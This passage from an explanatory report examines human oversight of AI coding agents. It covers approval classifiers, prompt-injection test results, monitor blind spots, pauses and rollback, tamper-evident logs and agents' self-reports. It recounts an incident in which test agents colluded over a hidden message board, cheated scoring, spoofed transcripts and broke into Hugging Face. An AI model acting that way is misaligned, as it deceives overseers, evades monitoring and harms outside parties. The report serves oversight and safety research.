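It is harder to establish whether those were the right three questions. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved. This shows that it rarely blocks what users would allow, but users may have approved some of those requests without reading them, so their agreement doesn't establish that the decisions were safe. On artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of action that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. The second figure falls to 90.2% when it includes destructive deletions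 and tampering with data, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer can see the agent's visible messages and the results of its earlier actions, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. It can also look things up itself. Seeing more may help the reviewer understand an unusual request, but it also exposes the reviewer to the kind of persuasion that Anthropic wanted to avoid. If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex stops the agent's current turn. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantees and doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

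Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 scenarios with hidden hostile instructions, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had very few successful attacks left to prevent. The OpenAI model's rate was 19.03% with full access, which suggests that the sandbox and Auto-review together prevented some harm. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

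### Whether people still exercise control

The companies' main argument is that frequent approval requests weaken oversight. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch off the sandbox, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. Other companies reported the same problem in response to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to people, and Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a central weakness.

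Critics reply that a model can have blind spots too, and may share them with the agent it checks. Vaughan (2026) notes that the Codex reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent. Claude Code's classifier is also a Claude model by default. Adding more models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that monitors that all read the same document can fail together.

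*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured such shared errors in two automated agents that sorted cases by urgency. Each was wrong about 20% of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. The two agreed in 90.6% of the cases where the system dangerously underrated the urgency, so a company that escalated only disagreements would have missed most of these cases. The 90.6% may overstate the problem, since the system had already applied a cautious override that could have removed errors where the agents disagreed. The exact figures also may not apply to approving an agent's actions, which is a different task.

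Another objection is that the vendor chooses the threshold for most users. The threshold reflects a judgment about how much harm is worth risking to avoid an interruption, and the users and their customers may suffer that harm. Vonk (2026) had chosen auto mode for his own work, but observed in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also covers people who never thought about it. Users can return to manual approval and add their own rules, but they can't change the limits of three and 20 blocks. Vendors also benefit when agents get more done, and Anthropic says business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

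The most basic objection is that a person who sees three actions in 10,000 doesn't control the other 9,997. Defenders of machine screening can answer that people set the rules and keep the hard cases. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives examples from three companies that use Claude Code. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action himself when working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

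These people have decided which actions need their judgment and know enough about auto mode to recognize when not to rely on it. That comes close to the understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require of a responsible person. But Anthropic published the examples to promote the product, and the examples provide little evidence about users who accepted the default. Turan suggests a stricter standard, under which people would consent to hand over specific kinds of decisions after seeing how reliable the system is, and could take those decisions back.

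The reply also depends on the software recognizing a hard case. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from uncertainty about what the user had authorized, which the user could often have settled in a few seconds. For example, someone who asked for a cleanup could easily answer "Do you want me to overwrite the history?", but they never get the chance if the classifier treats doubtful consent as permission.

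The programmer in the billing example could write a rule that requires a prompt before any deletion. But these rules match the wording of a command, so they could miss some deletions. It would be safer to move the invoices somewhere the agent can't change them and keep the rule for the remaining files.

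## Limiting speed, pausing and undoing

Rules and classifiers that screen commands let some harmful ones through. When that happens, a person can limit the damage only by stopping the agent in time. Something has to alert the person, the person has to decide what to do, and the stop has to take effect. Intervention is useful only if

t(alert) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time from the first wrong action until the damage becomes serious.

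Suppose the billing agent starts deleting the wrong files at two a second. An alert appears after 10 seconds, the programmer needs 60 seconds to understand it and decide, and the agent takes 5 seconds to stop. In those 75 seconds it deletes 150 files. If the software allows only ten deletions a minute, the agent deletes about a dozen.

This assumes that the alert still appears after 10 seconds, but many alerts depend on a count. If this one goes off at the twentieth deletion, it will appear after 10 seconds at full speed but after two minutes under the cap. In that case, the capped agent would delete about 31 files before it stopped. The cap still prevents most of the damage, but whoever sets it should also lower the number of deletions that triggers the alert.

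The software could instead pause the agent as soon as the alert goes off. The programmer can then take ten minutes to decide without losing more files, and even the uncapped agent deletes only 30. A false alarm wastes only the time the agent spends idle.

### The Flash Crash

Financial markets have used automatic pauses for decades. The best-known one lasted five seconds, during the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

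At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 of them, worth about $1.9 billion, according to the official report as quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

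At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, prices stabilized and then began to rise.

In a passage quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the regulators' staff concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. A five-second pause is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, but traders who had already watched it fall for 13 minutes may have been ready to buy. The exchange had chosen the trigger in advance, so nobody had to decide at the time to pause trading.

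The timing suggests that the pause helped, and slides from the SEC (2010) place the start of the rebound at the pause. But this was a single event, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by bringing buyers back.

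The pause also covered only the futures contract. A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45, and some briefly traded for a penny or for $100,000. An advisory committee later judged the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because nobody stopped a faulty program for about 45 minutes.

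Knight was updating the software that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held code for a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched that function on, so orders reaching the eighth server activated it. The old code used to stop when it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest.

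On August 1, 2012, the eighth server received 212 customer orders. For each order, it kept sending new orders to the market even after it had bought or sold enough shares to fill it. This led to over four million trades.

From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In terms of the condition above, the relevant information arrived early, but nobody received an effective alert.

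Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were collecting in an account that Knight used for several purposes, which made their source hard to identify.

The technology team then looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If staff had disconnected the router first, they could have looked for the cause without losing an average of $10 million a minute.

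An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions eventually totaled about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working limit could have blocked further orders in about a second.

### Controls on automated trading

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have such limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule still requires *pre-trade limits*, which check an order before it enters the market. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.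 The broker must also try to block orders that appear erroneous, including duplicates, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

A pre-trade limit works no matter how slowly people react, but only if someone sets it sensibly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the body that oversees American brokers, lists recent failings. Some firms set limits too high for their business or couldn't show why they had chosen them. Some lacked procedures to ensure that temporary increases ended. Others relied on several separate systems without considering their combined effect. The same mistakes are possible with agents. For example, if ten agents each have a limit of ten deletions a minute, together they can delete 100 files a minute.

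A *circuit breaker* pauses trading in a whole market or a single share after a large price move. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. Under current US rules, trading in a share normally stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, except late in the day.

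A *kill switch* stops one firm's trading. The European Union requires one in RTS 6, a 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, and its monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of the event. But a kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades. When Knight finally stopped its router, it still had to get rid of billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

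RTS 6 also requires trading systems to switch off a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff switches it on again. If that person is distracted or unsure, the strategy stays off. An agent could have a similar limit on deletions, so that it would stay paused if the person overseeing it wasn't paying attention.

### Handing control back at short notice

Some systems, such as a car on a motorway, can't simply pause while a person works out what is happening. In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control when an automated car asks them to. The average was about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h covers 90 meters. Averages from different experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers generally took over sooner in urgent situations and later if they were holding a device such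 as a phone.

Drivers may not drive well immediately after taking the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, people needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. When Eriksson and Stanton let drivers take over at their own pace in 2017, some needed more than 25 seconds to do so. Much of this research uses simulators, and participants usually expect a request to take over at some point, so a driver who has been reading for an hour might do worse.

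Under international rules for automated lane-keeping, the car normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond. If the driver doesn't, the car begins a maneuver to stop safely.

A programmer who returns to an agent after 40 minutes may have more to catch up on than a driver, who can see the road. The driving figures can't show how long the programmer needs to catch up, but they suggest that the 60 seconds for a decision in the deletion example could be optimistic. However, an agent can usually wait for a decision, whereas a car that stops in its lane may cause an accident.

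In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

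In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported an incoming missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the crew to make their launchers ready, without telling them to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The person responsible for an automated system has to decide beforehand what it will do if nobody answers in time. For the billing agent, waiting does little harm. For an agent that keeps a hospital's computers running or blocks an attack on a network, a pause can also cause harm, so its designers need to specify a safe minimum of work for it to continue.

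### From approving to interrupting

Some users of coding agents already rely more on interruption than on approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, a share that rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

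Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The interruptions suggest that at least some of these users are still watching, although higher auto-approval alone could mean that users are taking less care.

There are other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that manual approval was the default when users started. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the outset.

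Users mostly interrupt for ordinary reasons. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but the figures don't show how many, or how often a user interrupted too late.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In the deletion example, the programmer needs 75 seconds to stop the agent, so half of all turns would end before a stop could take effect. A very small share of turns lasted much longer, and the length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. A user has time to intervene in a turn that long but may have stopped watching.

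Agents can also interrupt themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. When the agent stops to ask, there is no delay while a person notices the problem. However, Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

### Slowing, holding and staging an agent's actions

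The main ways to give people more time, or to make their slowness matter less, limit different kinds of damage.

| Control | What it limits | Main cost | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions completed before someone responds | Large legitimate jobs take longer | Serious harm from a single action |
| Spending cap | Total money spent | Valid payments stop when the money runs out | Harm that involves no spending |
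| Delayed execution | Harm that someone notices during the delay | Later steps may have to wait | Harm that nobody notices in time |
| Staging | Changes to the live system before release | Making a copy and reviewing it | Messages or data sent out of the copy |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Lasting changes to saved data | Storage, and the loss of later work | Effects outside the saved system |

An agent limited to r actions a minute completes about rT actions before it stops if the response time is T minutes. This estimate is useful only if the limit counts the right thing. One command can delete a folder with 10,000 files, so a limit of ten commands a minute may not prevent the loss, while a limit on files deleted would slow it. A limit on files would also slow legitimate work. Deleting 1,000 unwanted files takes about eight minutes at two a second and 100 minutes at ten a minute. The programmer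 could lift the limit for that job, provided it is restored afterwards.

A spending cap holds even if nobody is watching, but one that resets every day limits only the rate of spending. If an agent may spend $2,000 a day and nobody checks for a week, it can spend $14,000.

Delayed execution holds an action for a set time in case someone objects. Gmail's "undo send", for example, holds an email for up to 30 seconds. That suits a person who notices a mistake just after clicking. In the deletion example, however, the programmer needs at least 70 seconds for the alert and the decision, so an email on a 30-second delay would already have gone. A five-minute delay would be long enough if the programmer was at the desk, but not at night.

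The default action at the end of the delay also matters. Aircraft operators in Cummings and Mitchell's study missed things even when the software would fire unless they vetoed it. Letting the action expire when nobody answers is safer, although an unsent email can also do harm.

In *staging*, the agent works on a copy of the system, and its changes reach the live version only when a person or a program releases them. Programmers routinely do this by keeping an agent's edits on a separate branch of the code. The billing agent could badly damage the copy without affecting customers, so nobody would need to react quickly while it worked. But a person who reviews the changes before release has to judge them all together, and can miss the same things as any other reviewer of a bundle. Staging also doesn't prevent effects outside the copy. For example, if the copy contains real customer records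 and has internet access, the agent can still leak them.

### Undo and damage confinement

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for running agents that combines undo with what they call damage confinement. They argue that a person can often judge the result of an action much more easily than the code that is about to produce it. The agent therefore acts first, and the user then decides whether to keep the result. For actions that can't be undone, the user limits the possible harm in advance, for example by letting the agent read email but not send any.

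GoEX offers two kinds of undo. One performs an opposite action, such as adding a database entry back after deleting it. The other saves the earlier state and restores it. With this second kind, a database change becomes permanent only when the user confirms it. Restoring a saved state is more reliable, but it uses more computing power and can make other users of the database wait. Opposite actions avoid the wait, but a language model may have to invent them and can get them wrong.

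The action that reverses another can be harder to specify than it looks. Reversing "send a Slack message", for example, requires knowing how many messages to delete. For databases, GoEX can test a proposed reversal on a small stand-in database, but the language model also creates the stand-in, so the test may repeat the model's mistake. For online services, the software records whether each reversal worked and can use that record next time. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but the first failure could be the one that causes serious harm.

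The damage confinement in GoEX was also basic. It searched the user's request for the name of a service to decide which passwords or keys the agent needed. A request to send a Slack message would release the Slack key but not the one for the user's bank. However, a request that included "don't touch my bank account" could release the bank key.

Patil and colleagues don't test their claim that results are easier to judge than the process behind them, and they accept that it isn't always true. For example, tasting a cake is better than checking the recipe, but with an audit report it may be better to check the process. In the Magentic-UI studies, people who judged the agent's finished answers missed nearly half of the wrong ones. This is another reason to doubt the claim, and it limits the value of an undo button, since people won't undo a result they think is fine.

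Late discovery also means that undoing a change erases more work. Suppose the company saves a checkpoint of its billing database every 30 minutes, and the agent makes a harmful change at a random moment. On average, the last clean checkpoint is 15 minutes older than the change. If somebody notices the change two hours later, going back to that checkpoint erases about two and a quarter hours of everyone's work. Saving checkpoints twice as often would preserve only seven or eight more minutes of work, while noticing the change after one hour would preserve 60. Reversing only the agent's changes would avoid most of the loss, but only if no later work depends on them.

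Stopping an agent halfway can also leave a system worse off than finishing or never starting would. If the billing agent has renamed a field in half of the files, the software may not run. GoEX has an option to treat a group of actions as a unit, so that the system returns to its starting state if any of them fails.

### Recovery when there is no clean undo

If no checkpoint is available, someone has to repair the damage step by step, and companies may want agents to do this too. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested in *Lost in Recovery* whether agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard can get back to an earlier state. They took tasks the agent had completed successfully, led it off course partway through, and allowed it at most ten steps to recover. They then replayed the rest of the original actions and counted the recovery as a failure if these no longer produced the right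 result, even if the screen had looked correct.

When left to continue, even the strongest agents seldom restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the best of the open models tested, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Explicitly asking agents to return to a particular earlier state raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, so they had some ability to recover that they weren't using. Even then, no agent recovered reliably. Trying to recover can also add new mistakes. In full tasks, EvoCUA's success rate fell from 55% to 52% when it tried to recover from errors, though this could be chance because there were only two runs of each kind.

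The replay test also matters for human reviewers. Bang and colleagues give the example of a hidden settings file that has changed while the screen looks the same. A programmer who asks the agent to put everything back and then glances at the result could easily miss the change. A checkpoint made by separate software and stored where the agent can't alter it is more dependable than the agent's own repair.

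Some damage can be reduced but not undone. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how people want an agent to respond after harm has occurred. In one scenario, an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious. The agent could quickly disconnect the computer from the network, or it could erase the disk, reinstall everything and change all the passwords.

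In 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans, people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to more thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.15). An agent that picks the plan most people would choose may therefore pick one that its own user would reject.

Li and colleagues used the comparisons to train a small model to choose among ten plans proposed by the agent, then tested it on 50 tasks built around harmful situations. They estimate that human judges would prefer the agent's recovery with the model to its recovery without it 67% of the time. This doesn't show how often either recovery repaired the damage. People may also prefer poor plans after a security breach, where a quick fix can leave an intruder in the system. The method starts only after something has detected the harm, so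 it doesn't make detection faster.

### Actions that can't be undone

In another of the 50 tasks, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data to a channel the whole company can read. It deletes the message, checks who has access to the file, reposts it in the right place and tells the people concerned. These steps are sensible, but they can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already opened the spreadsheet.

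Rollback also can't undo an agent's disclosures. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't replace a customer's medical history. It can apologize for an email, and it may recover a payment if the recipient cooperates. Because rollback can't undo any of these effects, the company has to control the actions beforehand, by requiring approval, delaying them or denying the agent access.

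Requiring a person to approve every irreversible action may be practical if such actions are rare. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that performs 720 actions an hour would send a person about six approval requests an hour. But the 0.8% figure comes from a Claude model's judgment of single actions, and nearly half of the sample was software engineering. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

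A change that is easy to undo can have effects that can't be undone once somebody acts on it. If billing software sends invoices at midnight, the programmer can reverse a mistake in the tax calculation before then. Afterwards, restoring the old code won't recall the invoices, and some customers may already have paid the wrong amount.

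## Logs that let people reconstruct what happened

Once the wrong invoices have gone out, the company has to find out which customers received them, which change caused the error and who allowed it. The agent may have performed hundreds of actions since then. The company can use a log to answer these questions only if software recorded the relevant facts as the events happened.

For the command that emptied the temporary folder, a useful entry might look like this:

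| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Billing agent 3, its model version, working for J. Smith | Which system acted, and for whom? |
| Time and order | 14:32:07 UTC, action 212 | What came before and after? |
| Exact action | The full command, with the folder's complete path | What did the agent ask for? |
| State before and after | 14 files, then none | What changed? |
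| Permission | Approved by J. Smith, no allow-rule used | Why did the software let it run? |
| Parent task | "Fix the failing billing tests", step 6 of the plan | What was it for? |
| Human review | Command on screen for 4 seconds, list of files closed | What could the reviewer have known? |

An entry that read only "deleted temporary files, approved" would omit most of this. The last field matters because the approval looks the same whether the reviewer was careless or never saw the list of files. Researchers could time the Utah judges' reviews only because the warrant system had kept such a record. But time on screen gives only the longest a person could have spent reading, since Smith may have been away from the screen while the prompt was open.

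### Putting events in order

Numbering a single agent's actions is enough to record their order. When agents run on different machines, their clocks may disagree, which can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose agent A deletes a file at 12:00:05 and tells agent B, which cancels the file's backup two seconds later. If B's clock is four seconds slow, B logs the cancellation at 12:00:03, before the deletion that prompted it.

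The computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a solution in 1978 that doesn't need accurate clocks. Each agent keeps a counter, adds 1 for every event and attaches the current number to each message it sends. An agent with counter C that receives a message numbered m sets its counter to

max(C, m) + 1

If agent A's deletion is number 40 and its message to agent B is number 41, B numbers the receipt 42 and the cancellation 43, even if B's own counter had only reached 12. A cause therefore always has a lower number than its effect. A lower number doesn't prove that one action caused another, because unrelated actions are numbered too. The method also fails if agents communicate through a channel that doesn't carry the counters.

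### Making changes to the log visible

Anyone who can edit a log can also remove the evidence against them. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry itself and on the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

In a simplified log, each entry records the number of files deleted and a fingerprint, which is the last three digits of 37 × (previous fingerprint + files deleted). The first entry uses 100 as the previous fingerprint. Someone later changes the second entry from 14 files to 4.

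| Entry | Files deleted | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 37 × 103 = 3,811, so 811 | 811 |
| 2 | 14, changed to 4 | 37 × 825 = 30,525, so 525 | 37 × 815 = 30,155, so 155 |
| 3 | 2 | 37 × 527 = 19,499, so 499 | 37 × 157 = 5,809, so 809 |

If the editor leaves the old fingerprints in place, the second entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If the editor replaces only that fingerprint, the third entry fails the check. If the editor recalculates all the fingerprints, the chain is consistent but ends in 809 instead of 499. The company can notice this only if it kept a copy of the 499 somewhere the editor couldn't reach. With that copy, the company can also detect when someone has cut off the last few entries.

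The toy rule is easy to get around, because 1,014 deletions would give the same second fingerprint as 14. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. But a perfect chain still can't reveal an action the software never logged or an entry that was false from the start.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that included some impossible tasks, and many looked for ways to cheat the scoring. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised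 message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the following sequence:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes the first unexpected file to a shared internal service |
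| May 12 | An agent posts the first message there, asking for a missing file |
| About May 26 | An internal team sees agents using the message board and the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym and find a message board, but advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The service fails, and responders discover that agents had taken control of it |
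| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

OpenAI made the connection 69 days after the first message, 23 days after the June alert and nine days after the break-in began. Throughout that time, its systems recorded what the agents did. The records later allowed a detailed reconstruction, but they did not help stop anything while people left them unread or decided that no action was necessary.

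The June alert is the more troubling case because responders investigated it, found the message board and traced the activity to the right test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize in early July that communication between agents was significant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But staff expect some suspicious activity in a test of hacking skills, and one alert among many would have looked less ominous in June than it does now.

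OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company made this estimate when it already understood the incident, and the system's practical benefit depends on how many false alarms it also raises. Agents can also do a lot in an hour. On the July message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours, about 400 an hour.

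### How the investigators read the record

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembling the pieces left about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

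Spending 30 seconds on each of those messages would take one person 525 hours. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Even at one million tokens each, they would total roughly a billion words, which would take one person about 34 working years to read at 240 words a minute.

So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These "analysis agents" ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They searched all the transcripts for particular kinds of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people, and selected passages for the investigators to read. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could but had to trust much of the analysis.

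The analysis agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis did not plainly call this deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it deliberately misled them, although they found no instance of this.

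Comparing the message board with the transcripts helped the investigators test whether the evidence was complete. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They took 15 messages about the attack from the board and could find the author of only three in those transcripts. A later check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity, and the company then supplied a much fuller one. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them.

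The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The test also overrepresented stretches with many known times, where estimation is easiest. An error of 12 seconds is small enough for a daily chronology, but 700 agents that each act every five seconds would perform 1,680 actions in that time. It can therefore remain unclear which agent did something first. For example, at least three agents seem to have falsified records before the agent whose method became popular, but Wijk and colleagues say the apparent order may result from errors in the estimated times.

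Agents wanted to change their records because they wrongly believed the scoring system would read them. They edited the log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a different mechanism recorded. However, some found ways to make a transcript show a false command or result. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the result "SPOOFTEST".

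OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may concern different logs, but neither explains why they differ. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and they might have missed a subtler one. A hash chain would not have helped, because it would have preserved the false entry. A separate record of what changed on the machine might have exposed it.

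The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment early on July 12. They can't rule out that agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, though they consider this unlikely. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards and response had worked, so there is no independent account of the June decision to let the test continue. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation, including how training produced such behavior, could take weeks or months.

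### Summaries of summaries

Companies that run agents face the same reading problem every day. In 2025 Anthropic described *hierarchical summarization*, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries. A reviewer starts with the overview and opens the lower levels when something looks wrong.

The second-level overview can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. If 50 sessions each create one account on the same website, each session's summary looks innocent, but the overview could reveal that someone is building a network of fake accounts. This works only if the session summaries mention the accounts.

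Each level also discards information. A session summary may keep "cleaned up temporary files" and lose the name of the folder, the failed attempts and the order of the steps. The overview may then keep "routine maintenance in 40 sessions" and lose the one session that was different. If a harmful detail has a probability a of surviving the first summary and b of surviving the second, it reaches the reviewer with probability

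a × b

If an important event has a 90% chance of surviving the first level of summary and an 80% chance of surviving the second, it has a 72% chance of reaching the reviewer, who still has to recognize it. Summarizers keep what their instructions describe as important, so they may systematically drop new kinds of misbehavior that the instructions don't cover. The first search for deception in the Hugging Face transcripts missed the falsified commands altogether. Linking each statement in a summary to the original entries lets a reviewer check that statement, but doesn't show what the summary omits.

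A later test gave the method limited support. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could monitor agents that were carrying out harmful requests, such as disabling a firewall. The monitors averaged 77% accuracy. Hierarchical summarization improved performance by up to 13%, but the researchers still considered monitoring unreliable.

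Even a monitor with 77% accuracy would be hard to use where harm is rare. Suppose it is right 77% of the time about both harmful and harmless sessions, and five sessions in 1,000 are harmful. It will flag about four of the five, along with about 229 harmless ones. The monitors in this test were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### What agents say they did

When a coding agent finishes, the programmer usually gets a summary that the agent wrote itself. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the logs of real coding sessions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions and 355,942 recorded actions. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

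They also gave a language model the report alone and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored each list with F₁, which combines precision (the share of listed actions that were correct) and recall (the share of real actions on the list):

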